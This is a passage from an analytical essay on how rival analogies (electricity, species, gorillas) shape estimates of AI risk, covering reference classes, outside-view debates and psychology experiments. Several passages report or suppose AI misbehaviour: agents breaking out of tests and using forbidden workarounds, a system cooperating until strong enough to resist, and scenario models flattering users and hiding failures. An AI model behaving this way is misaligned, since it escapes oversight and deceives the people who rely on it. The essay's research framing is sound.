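| 5% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 27% | 2.7% |

Someone who gives the species class a weight of 5% is nearly sure that AI is an ordinary technology, but their estimate is still about 16 times the technology rate. Almost all of that estimate comes from the view they think is probably wrong. If the species class has a rate of 30%, they would need to give it a weight below about a third of 1% to keep the total under 0.2%.

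The mixture also shows that people can waste effort refining the technology rate. At equal weights, raising that rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, only moves the total from about 15% to 15.5%, so whether there have been 100 technologies or 1,000 hardly matters to anyone who takes the comparison with species seriously. Lohn cites a study in which two groups of forecasters put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%. On the illustrative figures, the lower estimate corresponds to no weight on the species class and the higher one to about 83%.

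The dispute is therefore about the weight, which evidence can change. Suppose researchers observe some behavior that is three times as likely if AI systems resemble a species as if they resemble ordinary tools. Someone who started with a weight of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 3 to 19. The weight rises to about 14%, and their estimate of the overall risk rises from 1.6% to 4.2%. For someone who started with a weight of 50%, the weight rises to 75% and the estimate of overall risk from 15% to 22.5%. The same evidence raises both people's estimates, although they still disagree.

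This method is easy to abuse. Anyone can invent a frightening class, such as summoned demons, give it a weight of 5% because that sounds modest, and produce an alarming total. Even a small weight needs a reason. For the species class, the reason would have to be that AI systems have, or will have, goals of their own and the means to pursue them. The mixture also assumes that AI belongs to one class or the other. A third class, for species that people bred, such as dogs, might carry a different risk from either.

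### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the *reference class problem*. Any single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the case itself doesn't determine which frequency to use.

An insurer could set a new driver's premium by age, sex, town or model of car, and each would give a different number. If the insurer combines them, the group of comparable drivers shrinks with each added detail until it contains only the new driver, who has no record yet.

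In a 2007 paper, Alan Hájek argued that this problem arises in some form for all the main accounts of probability, including those that define it as a frequency, a tendency in things, or a rational degree of belief. He proposed treating *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. There would then be one probability of catastrophe given that AI is a new technology and another given that it is a more capable agent, but no single probability for AI by itself.

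This explains well why both sides can defend their figures, but it doesn't settle which figure to act on, and legislators still have to choose one when they vote on a law.

Insurers get around the reference class problem by having many customers, which lets them test which groupings would have best predicted last year's crashes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions does help, and that statistical tools can keep the problem small across all of them, though they can't solve it for one individual. The arrival of AI more capable than humans would be a single event, with no earlier arrivals to test a reference class against.

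### The dispute over the "outside view"

Many people nevertheless think that starting from past cases is the sensible default. The advice comes from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished the *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, from the *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They said they had finished earlier work one day before the deadline too, so a forecast based on that experience would have been more accurate than one based on their plans.

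Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took an outside view of machine intelligence in 2008. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he treats history as a series of abrupt transitions to much faster growth. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From this he projected that the next era would have a doubling time of one or two weeks. The projection is sensitive to how it is calculated, since dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speedups gives results from about three to 14 weeks.

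A LessWrong contributor put the intelligence explosion in the reference class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had been right 0% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the moment when human design joined evolution. He would conclude from that class that people who expect business as usual look foolish afterward. He called the exchange "reference class tennis" because each side can answer any reference class with another.

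Yudkowsky accepts the experiments on students. He argues that the outside view worked in them because the new essay resembled the old essays about as closely as the old ones resembled each other, so the old essays were a good guide to the new one. Farming and industry are much less alike than two essays, and AI differs greatly from both. He also suspects that people often choose a reference class to suit a conclusion they have already reached, then cite the outside view as a reason to stop arguing. He prefers to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be weak and vague.

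Hanson denied that he was trying to stop anyone. In *Parsing The Parable*, a reply to an earlier post by Yudkowsky, he wrote that his was neither the only outside view nor necessarily the best, and that inside and outside views are "typically of roughly comparable value". Uncertainty weakens both methods, because it makes it harder to choose a reference class and harder to know which causes matter. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he asked how well abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had served other people who relied on them.

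Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the experiments, which don't support forecasts based on three or four very different events. Hanson is right that this doesn't make the inside view reliable. Forecasters who reason from causes also need grounds for trusting that method, and nobody has a record of correct predictions about AIs more capable than people.

*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists practices that people described as taking the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He objects that the other practices get credit for the success of reference classes in experiments, so he recommends that people drop the term and say what they are doing.

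Kokotajlo also quotes a claim that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. He calls this exactly backwards, since the method would work far better if there had been many such arrivals. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, whose cases can be fewer and less similar. By that description, electricity and gorillas are both analogies, and the experiments on students don't support relying on either.

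One reviewer disagreed with the ban because they found the distinction useful. They thought people should ask what someone means by "outside view" instead of giving up the term. Kokotajlo called that milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Either policy would improve the debate over AI, because a speaker who has to list their cases can't easily present a feeling as a statistic.

### "But AI is different"

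People who worry about AI often answer base-rate arguments by saying that AI is different. In 2026 a critic charged that nobody can test this answer. Skeptics who point out that practical obstacles slowed every earlier technology are told that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around them, and those who say today's models seem manageable are told that the danger lies in later ones. Nobody has specified these later models in detail, so people can claim whatever differences from the past would support their argument. The critic added that historians still dispute what ended slavery, even with full archives, and that predicting an unprecedented system by argument alone should be harder.

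The charge is fair against the bare claim that this case is different, because someone who can always find another difference never has to change their mind. Hanson had made a similar point in 2008, when he recalled people saying during the dot-com boom that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies.

But the critic's comparison can be just as hard to test. Someone who says AI is just another technology can call every harm so far an ordinary teething problem and every warning about later systems science fiction.

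The better reply is to name the difference and say why it matters. One response to the critic did this for jobs. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but nobody had a clear account of how they could, whereas there is an obvious way AI might. The fact that they didn't is therefore only weak evidence about whether AI will. The same person thought the history of technology was a good guide to how quickly companies will adopt AI, because the causes of delay are much the same.

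A difference between AI and earlier technologies matters to the question of control only if it removes something that kept those technologies from ending humanity. Earlier technologies did nothing unless somebody used them, and they didn't act against the people trying to stop them.

Researchers can test the claim that AI systems, unlike motors, will work around attempts to restrain them. They can give agents a task, block the easiest way to finish it, forbid the alternatives, and count how often the agents use a forbidden one. The weight on the species class should fall if that share stays near zero as models become more capable and the tasks become longer, and it should rise if the share rises. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 are evidence for the claimed difference, since earlier technologies such as the printing press never did anything similar, but they don't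 show how often agents behave this way.

Ordinary testing can't settle some of the named differences. For example, someone might claim that a system will cooperate until it is strong enough to win, and only then resist. We would expect a weak system to behave well whether or not this is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Researchers can test part of the claim by having a weak model supervise a stronger one and checking whether the stronger one exploits the gap in ability. The critic's objection still holds for whatever those experiments can't test, and anyone who gives such a claim a large weight should admit that it rests on argument rather than a record of cases.

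## Evidence on whether analogies form beliefs or follow them

Someone who gives 50% weight to the view that AI belongs in the same category as species may have got that figure from hearing the gorilla analogy, or may use the analogy because they already held the view. Seeing AI as an agent may also have led to both. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that changes one factor, such as the analogy people hear or what they believe, and checks whether the other changes.

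Psychologists have worked on these questions for more than 40 years, mostly with problems about war, crime and law.

### When researchers supply the analogy

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science undergraduates how to resolve an invented international crisis. One version evoked the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and officials meeting in Winston Churchill Hall. Another evoked the Vietnam War, with refugees fleeing in small boats and the hall named after Dean Rusk, who was secretary of state during much of that war. These details had no bearing on whether to intervene, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

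Gilovich also gave 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches descriptions of invented players. They rated a player higher when the description contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Their expertise evidently didn't prevent the comparison from influencing them. But none of them had previously taken a position on these players, whereas many experts on AI risk have publicly argued for their views.

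The samples are too small to show how strong the effect is. Even if we divide 42 students into only two groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). With a margin that wide, it would be hard to tell a slight effect from a very large one.

Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested far more people, 1,482 students across five experiments published in 2011. Students read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison and proposed what to do about it. In one experiment, the reports differed by a single word. When the report called crime a beast, 71% of students proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police or prisons. When it called crime a virus, 54% did, and more students proposed dealing with causes such as poverty. The gap between Republicans and Democrats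 was only about half as large. Few students thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both reports.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky found no effect when they moved the metaphor to the end of the report, which suggests that a metaphor works by guiding how people interpret the facts that follow it. If so, the gorilla comparison should most influence people who hear it before learning much about AI, and have very little effect on someone who has been reading about AI for ten years.

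Other researchers had trouble replicating the result. In 2014, Gerard Steen and two colleagues reported four experiments that included a version of the report without the metaphor. In two of them, they asked for people's preferences both before and after the reading. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, even without a metaphor, and the choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky answered in 2015 that opinion about crime had shifted since their first experiments, and that the metaphors still had an influence when the materials were updated. Both teams may be right if the effect is real but depends on the wording and on what people already think. In that case, the original 17-point difference can't be assumed to apply to a debate about AI.

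Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, is more confident. He calls well-chosen metaphors highly persuasive and cites research in which advocates used them to overcome fixed biases in politically divided communities. He expects views of AI to be especially open to this influence because AI is complex, people are anxious about it, and its consequences are hard to picture. His point about unfamiliar subjects is plausible and fits the result when the crime metaphor came last. The crime experiments provide less support for his point about fixed biases, because their readers had political leanings but no settled opinions about Addison.

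### When the belief changes first

The opposite experiment is to change people's opinion and then check whether they see the analogies differently. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, came close to this with a mock lawsuit. A company had sued a man over a message he posted on an internet bulletin board, and one disputed point was whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. College students rated the arguments before they knew anything about the case, then read it, reached a verdict, and rated the arguments again.

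The students' ratings moved toward whatever supported their verdict. Holyoak and Simon also gave some students different information about one issue in the case. This changed their verdicts and their views on the other issues, even those with almost no connection to the first. The students reported high confidence in their decisions, although the case was difficult and ambiguous.

This is good evidence that analogies can follow beliefs, even recent ones. These students had no stake in the lawsuit and formed their opinions within a single session, so this can happen with novices as well as experts. A person who has just decided that AI is dangerous may then find the gorilla comparison more convincing without having learned anything new about it. But a lawsuit forces people to choose a side, while someone thinking about AI can settle on a 10% risk and leave the conflicting comparisons unresolved.

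A study conducted during the 1991 Gulf War often comes up on this question, though it shows something else. President George H. W. Bush and his supporters compared the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents of the war warned of another Vietnam. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, surveyed 122 students in Los Angeles in the first two days of the war. They told the students to suppose that Saddam was Hitler, even if they disagreed, and to say who or what in the Second World War matched Bush, the United States, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

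About a third of the students gave no match for Bush, the United States, or both. Of the 42 whose answers were complete enough to analyze, 21 matched Bush to Franklin Roosevelt and the United States to itself, and 13 matched Bush to Churchill and the United States to Britain. Only eight mixed the two readings. The choice also affected how students matched other countries. Among those who gave a match for Saudi Arabia, half of the students who had matched the United States to itself chose Britain, while none of those who had already used Britain for the United States did.

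Spellman and Holyoak compare this to a drawing of a wire cube, which people can see facing either of two ways but not both at once. In a second experiment, they gave each of 76 other students one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but with different emphases. Among the students who gave one of the two consistent readings, 11 of the 12 who had read a history featuring Roosevelt and the United States chose that pair, compared with two of the 13 who had read one featuring Churchill and Britain.

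These results show that two people can accept the same analogy and mean different things by it, and that reading a few paragraphs of history can affect which meaning they choose. Some people likewise use the nuclear comparison to call for an international watchdog, while others use it to call for a new Manhattan Project. But the results don't show that people fit an analogy to their politics. The first survey asked for opinions about the Gulf crisis, but the paper doesn't compare them with the matches. Spellman and Holyoak also write that it would be no great exaggeration to say the United States went to war over an analogy. Their experiments don't test that claim, and leaders who had already decided to fight would have had good reason to mention Hitler.

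### Experts who were almost right

Philip Tetlock's research is the most relevant to people with a position to defend. In studies he published in 1998, he asked professional observers of world politics how close history had come to turning out differently. They tended to reject claims of near misses that threatened their theories. An expert who trusted nuclear deterrence, for example, would see little chance that the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in war.

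Tetlock then looked at experts whose forecasts had failed, and they treated near misses quite differently. Someone who had expected hard-liners to regain control of the Soviet Union could point out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded, so the forecast had almost come true. The tendency to defend forecasts this way was strongest among experts who disliked leaving questions open.

In other work, Tetlock told experts about supposed new findings from the Kremlin's archives, and varied which side of a historical dispute the findings supported. Experts found more fault with the research methods when the conclusions contradicted their own views.

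Some of this resistance is sensible. A person with good reasons to think deterrence is robust should doubt a story in which it almost failed, just as a doctor should double-check a test result that contradicts everything else about a patient. We can't tell from Tetlock's studies exactly how much of the resistance was reasonable. Using near misses to rescue one's own forecasts while dismissing them when they count against one's theories is harder to defend.

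Nobody has repeated these studies with AI researchers, using the Petrov incident or the history of printing as the analogy, so we don't know whether they would defend their views in the same way.

### Telling a reason from a justification

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to work from what people said and when they said it. Yuen Foong Khong developed a method for this in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam. Officials had compared Vietnam to Korea and other past conflicts, and skeptics suspected they did so only to justify a decision made on other grounds.

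Khong checked records of private meetings, where officials had no public to persuade, to see whether the comparisons came up before the decision. He also looked at the options the officials turned down. An analogy that guided the decision should help explain why they chose a particular level of force over milder and harsher alternatives, whereas one picked afterward to defend a war could be used to defend almost any way of fighting it. The method is limited because officials also try to persuade each other in private, and people can be wrong about their own reasons.

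Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind in 2023 is a good case for testing whether analogies form beliefs or follow them, because he stated his views publicly both before and after it. That May he left Google and began warning that AI might escape human control. He said he used to think AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so.

He gave technical reasons. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, but that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He inferred that these models might have a better way of learning than the brain. He also stressed that identical copies of a digital model can share what each has learned, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. In the same interview, he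 said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because the aliens spoke such good English.

On that evidence, Hinton adopted the technical reason and the alien comparison together. But he had used another comparison much earlier. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported that he had likened the question of whether people could control a superior AI to asking whether a child can control his parents. He allowed that a baby can control its mother, because of biological hardwiring, but said that less intelligent things did "not [have] a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. At the time he expected no such AI before 2070, and he kept working on the technology.

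The analogy came about eight years before Hinton's warnings and didn't prompt them. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of losing control of AI if it becomes much more intelligent than people. If they put the chance of AI becoming that intelligent within 30 years at 5%, the overall risk over that period is 2%. If they raise that chance to 60%, the risk becomes 24%, even though their view of the analogies hasn't changed. These figures are only an illustration, but Hinton's statements fit the pattern. He used the comparison to judge what would follow from superior AI, and the technical argument persuaded him that it was near.

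Geoffrey Hinton's tiger cub analogy, which he was using by 2025, looks more like a way of explaining a settled view than the source of it. But his hope that AI might be given something like maternal instincts goes back to an exception he made in 2015.

His change of mind may have other explanations. Many of his colleagues were becoming alarmed that spring, and the low mood he mentioned may have contributed. He may also remember his reasoning as tidier than it was. But mood alone doesn't explain why he gave such specific arguments about connections and copies. Dated notes or emails from the winter before would be better evidence than interviews, for the same reason Khong preferred minutes to speeches.

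The technical argument was also partly an analogy. Hinton had spent decades treating the brain as the model for AI, and he became worried when he concluded that AI differed from the brain in ways that favored AI. The comparison is open to the usual objections that a connection in a brain may do more than a number in a language model, and that GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It would be misleading to separate analogies from technical reasons in his case.

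### Research on AI itself

Surveys of opinion about AI mostly show which views go together, but not which came first. Field's survey, for example, found that respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to worry less about it.

Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes a much larger study of the public by Cheng and colleagues, released in 2025 and published in a journal in January 2026. They collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI, ranging from a tool to a thief, from a nationally representative US sample over 12 months. During that time the metaphors became warmer and more human but implied less competence, so people were not simply seeing AI as more human because they thought it was more capable. The warmth and competence of a person's metaphor also helped predict whether they trusted and used AI, even after accounting for demographics.

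The overview concludes from this that metaphors could be used to manipulate trust. That may be true, but the study can't show it, because the researchers asked people for their metaphors rather than assigning them. Someone might call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it. If the researchers asked the same people several times, they could see whether a person's metaphor or their trust changed first.

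A few experiments have assigned descriptions of AI at random. In a study with 470 participants, Allison Chen and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacity. If seeing AI as an agent makes people worry about control, such a change might also affect their risk estimates, but the experiment wasn't about catastrophe.

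In a 2020 experiment, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what seemed to be an AI assistant, after introducing it with a metaphor such as a toddler or a trained professional. Hidden human operators played the assistant without knowing which metaphor each participant had read. People rated the assistant more highly after a metaphor that suggested low competence, apparently because it exceeded their expectations. A comparison can therefore push people's judgment in the opposite direction from the one it suggests. Someone who hears AI compared to a tiger and then spends a month with a polite chatbot might end up less worried than someone who never heard the comparison.

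### A dispute about history itself

People's assumptions about history are another possible common cause. Fisher and Severini consider these assumptions more important to the dispute over AI than technical knowledge. They ask only why some people are sure AI will transform society and others doubt it, not whether it would help or harm humanity. In their account, the answer depends on whether a person thinks intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead that person thinks anyone can forecast, and whether that person expects technological progress to speed up, continue steadily or stall.

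Their best example is a long-running quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil believes that technology as a whole grows exponentially and will lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Modis believes that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis's research.

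Kurzweil and Modis could disagree over the same data because an exponential and an S-curve look alike at first. The standard S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and 50% lower at the halfway point. If technology is still far below its ceiling, even excellent measurements won't show which curve it is on, so Kurzweil and Modis have to rely on what they already think about history. Kurzweil says they differ only over how long the curves take to level off.

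This account explains well why someone might both compare AI to electricity and make a modest forecast for it, since both could come from a belief that large changes are always gradual. But Fisher and Severini support it by interpreting what people have written, not by measuring whether a change in someone's view of history changes their forecast. They also leave out whether outcomes will be good or bad, so the account can't explain why, for example, Altman in 2021 and Hinton in 2023 differed so much in mood when both expected AI to transform the world.

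Fisher and Severini write that the competing answers can't be proved scientifically, which goes too far if it means evidence can't count against them. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still growing. He called the forecast notional, and one miss doesn't refute his whole view of history, but it should lower our confidence in his method somewhat.

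### Novices, committed experts and the missing experiment

The evidence suggests that when people know little about a subject, a comparison they hear early can shift their judgment soon afterward. Nobody has established how large the shift is, and it seems to depend on details. The experiments on crime and foreign policy leave open whether it lasts a week. Tetlock's work makes it likely that experts committed to a theory interpret historical cases to suit it. Hinton's case suggests that such a person can still change their mind for a technical reason while keeping the same analogy. Commitment seems to matter more than expertise, since the football coaches were experts and an incidental comparison still influenced them.

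An experiment on AI would need both kinds of people, say 2,000 members of the public and 600 people who work on AI and have stated a position on its risks in writing. Each would first estimate the chance that people lose control of advanced AI this century, say whether they see AI as a tool or an agent, and mark which analogies they had heard before. Researchers would then assign each person at random to read one of four passages of the same length:

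1. the gorilla comparison;
2. the printing press comparison;
3. the point of the gorilla comparison without any animals, namely that a more capable agent with different goals may end up deciding what happens to a less capable one;
4. a passage on an unrelated subject.

The gorilla story contains an argument, so a third passage is needed to present that argument alone. If people who read only the argument change their estimates as much as those who read the story, the analogy added nothing to the argument's effect. Everyone would give a new estimate right after reading and another two weeks later, in a survey that doesn't mention the passage.

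With 500 members of the public per passage, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between two groups. With 150 experts per passage, they would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.32. But committed people's estimates should be stable. If the experts' answers before and after correlate at 0.9, adjusting for each person's first answer lowers the detectable difference to about 0.14. The researchers should also compare odds instead of percentages. In percentage points, a skeptic who doubles an estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% moves only a tenth as far as someone who goes from 25% to 26%.

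A second experiment, with different people, would give some participants news about when very capable AI will arrive, then test whether their preferred analogy changes. Evidence that it will arrive in five years instead of 30 is a reason to raise an estimate of the risk this decade, but it doesn't make AI more like a primate or less like a printing press. News about AI agents that broke out of a test would work less well, because it could make the animal comparison more accurate as well as more appealing. If people who receive the news about timing start to prefer the gorilla analogy, their analogy is following their estimate of the risk.

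Showing other participants videos like Chen's would test the common cause. The three explanations then make different predictions:

| What researchers change at random | If analogies form beliefs | If analogies follow beliefs | If a view of AI as tool or agent produces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analogy people read | Risk estimates move | Estimates hardly move | Estimates move only if the view of AI does |
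| News about how soon capable AI will arrive | Estimates move, preferred analogy stays | Both move | Estimates move, preferred analogy stays |
| A video presenting AI as a tool or an agent | Little changes until people hear a new analogy | Preferred analogy moves only if estimates do | Both move |

Results could differ between the two groups, and either group may well show a mixed pattern. Recruiting the committed experts would be the hardest part. Those who agree to take part may be more willing to change their minds than those who refuse, so researchers should record the published views of everyone they invite and check whether those who declined held stronger views.

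## Turning rival analogies into predictions that can be checked

Those experiments could show why people hold the analogies they do, but not which analogy fits AI. To find that out, people on both sides have to say what they expect to happen, and by when, before it happens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the causal feature that the analogy relies on.
2. Work out what that feature should lead people to observe by a given date, in terms an outsider could check.
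3. Have each side write down in advance how probable that observation is if its own analogy is right.
4. When the date arrives, compute the likelihood ratio: divide one side's probability for what happened by the other's.

Suppose Ellen compares AI with electricity and Frank compares it with a new species. They disagree about whether AI can do much before anyone adopts it. A motor does nothing to a neighbor's factory until the neighbor installs it, but rabbits can spread onto a neighbor's farm without the neighbor bringing them in. Ellen and Frank each estimate the probability that, by the end of 2027, an AI system that its developer has not released will accidentally cause at least $100 million of damage outside the developer's organization, as assessed by an insurer they have both agreed on. Ellen's estimate is 2% and Frank's is 20% (all the numbers in this example are illustrative).

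If the accident happens, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favor of Frank's view. Someone who had given that view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 10 to 4, or about 71%. If the accident doesn't happen, the ratio is only about 1.2 to 1 in favor of Ellen's view, because she had given that outcome 98% and Frank had given it 80%. The same person's 20% would then fall to about 17%.

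An accident raises the person's estimate by 51 points, while a quiet year lowers it by only three. This is fair to Ellen because the person gave an accident just a 5.6% chance, so the small chance of a large rise exactly balances the large chance of a small fall. Anyone who expects to become more confident whatever happens has made a mistake.

Ellen and Frank need to write their numbers down before they see the result, because afterward each could too easily explain it to fit their own view. Ellen could say that new machinery always has problems at first, and Frank could say he had expected the result.

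They can also combine several observations by multiplying the ratios, but only if the observations are independent given each view. Three such observations, each with a ratio of 2 to 1, give a combined ratio of 8 to 1. A company's revenue, valuation and number of customers largely measure the same success, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would exaggerate the evidence.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether questions this narrow are worth asking. Narayanan would rather test whole worldviews by collecting many indicators and using human judgment to decide which worldview they fit. He is right that no single question captures a claim such as "the outside world limits how fast AI develops". But people who judge only at the end can give the most weight to the indicators that favor their view,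 which is harder to do if they recorded a probability for each one beforehand.

### Two forecasts from April 2025

That same month, two forecasts appeared within two weeks of each other that offer a real case for this procedure.

*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, in dated installments that include numbers. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps to build the next. In 2027 its models go from fully automating programming to superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode on the group's later work, write that millions of people read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance, and that it ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

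The other forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and expects its effects to take decades. In *AI 2027*, AI systems become more capable and more dangerous whether or not the rest of society has adopted them. The same feature makes the comparison of AI with a new species alarming, although *AI 2027* is not itself an analogy.

| Subject | *AI as Normal Technology* | *AI 2027* |
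|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Takes decades; 2027 looks much like 2025 | Few people use general agents in 2025, but the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year in 2026 |
| AI doing AI research | Bottlenecks outside the AI prevent a leap to superintelligence | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 and leads to superintelligence in 2027 |
| Accidents | Arise when people deploy AI, and probably start small enough to learn from | Models flatter users and sometimes hide failures, but late 2025 has no incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 |
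| Loss of control | People can keep control without solving alignment | Superintelligent AI ends human control or lets a few people take it permanently |
| Institutional response | Governments should build resilience and avoid drastic intervention | Companies race each other and China |

The claims in *AI 2027* are easier to check than those in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* because more of them have dates. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025", according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, and they call their central claim a very weak one. *Lab vs. Life* points out that *AI 2027* is purely a prediction and doesn't endorse the choices it describes, whereas *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends policies. If governments ignored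 those recommendations and things went badly, it would be hard to say whether the essay had been wrong.

A cautious forecast is more likely to come true, but its success is weaker evidence for the view behind it. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor had given an uneventful 2027 a probability of 95% and their opponents had given it 80%. An uneventful year would then favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view by only about 1.2 to 1.

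Narayanan and Kapoor did make two bolder predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason evolution would have made humans as good as possible at such tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities come mostly from tools and training, not biology.

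In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they could reply that giving to a good cause isn't acting against one's own interests. The experiment would have been more informative if the two sides had agreed beforehand on whether a donation counts as acting against one's interests.

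### Where the two groups agree

In July 2025 members of both groups attended a workshop hosted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. That led to a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted and both groups revised.

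The statement relies on "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, so that they can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology before that point. They expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, and they expect that automating one part of AI research will not dramatically speed up the whole, because other parts will limit progress. Both also think strong AGI arriving within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, so it can be refuted.

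Neither group expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, while his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave 2033 and 2035 respectively. All three dates were later than their estimates when *AI 2027* came out. Both groups thought AI might match the best humans on every leading benchmark by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control anything critical.

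Their remaining disagreements mostly concern what happens later:

- **Reliability.** The *AI 2027* authors expect developers to fix everyday failures, such as the bungled flight booking, probably within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer, and think people will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years.
- **Self-improvement.** AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this the biggest disagreement, and expects AI to start a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to learn from the outside world, which would limit the speed of any such loop.
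- **Control.** Narayanan and Kapoor think people can contain misaligned systems by other means. The *AI 2027* authors agree about weak systems but expect those means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

By the forecasters' own account, then, most news before 2029 should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is suspicious when someone treats each new product or failure as proof of one view.

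### Adoption and revenue

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, half a point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted gradual adoption, but *AI 2027* also described agents struggling to find users in 2025, and its authors signed a statement that expects adoption to stay fairly gradual until strong AGI. The figure fits both views, so it is hardly any evidence for either.

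AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with what happened. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that annualized revenue was near $70 billion. If so, it has already passed the $55 billion that the scenario gave its leading company for 2026. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed, which is below the scenario's $2.5 trillion.

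*AI 2027* deserves credit for a precise revenue prediction that was, if anything, too low. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no figure for revenue, so nobody can say how far off they were. Revenue and the number of firms using AI can also diverge, because a survey counts a software company as one user whether it spends $100 on AI or $100 million. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. They note that almost a year after OpenAI added its "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day.

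### What AI can do, and AI doing AI research

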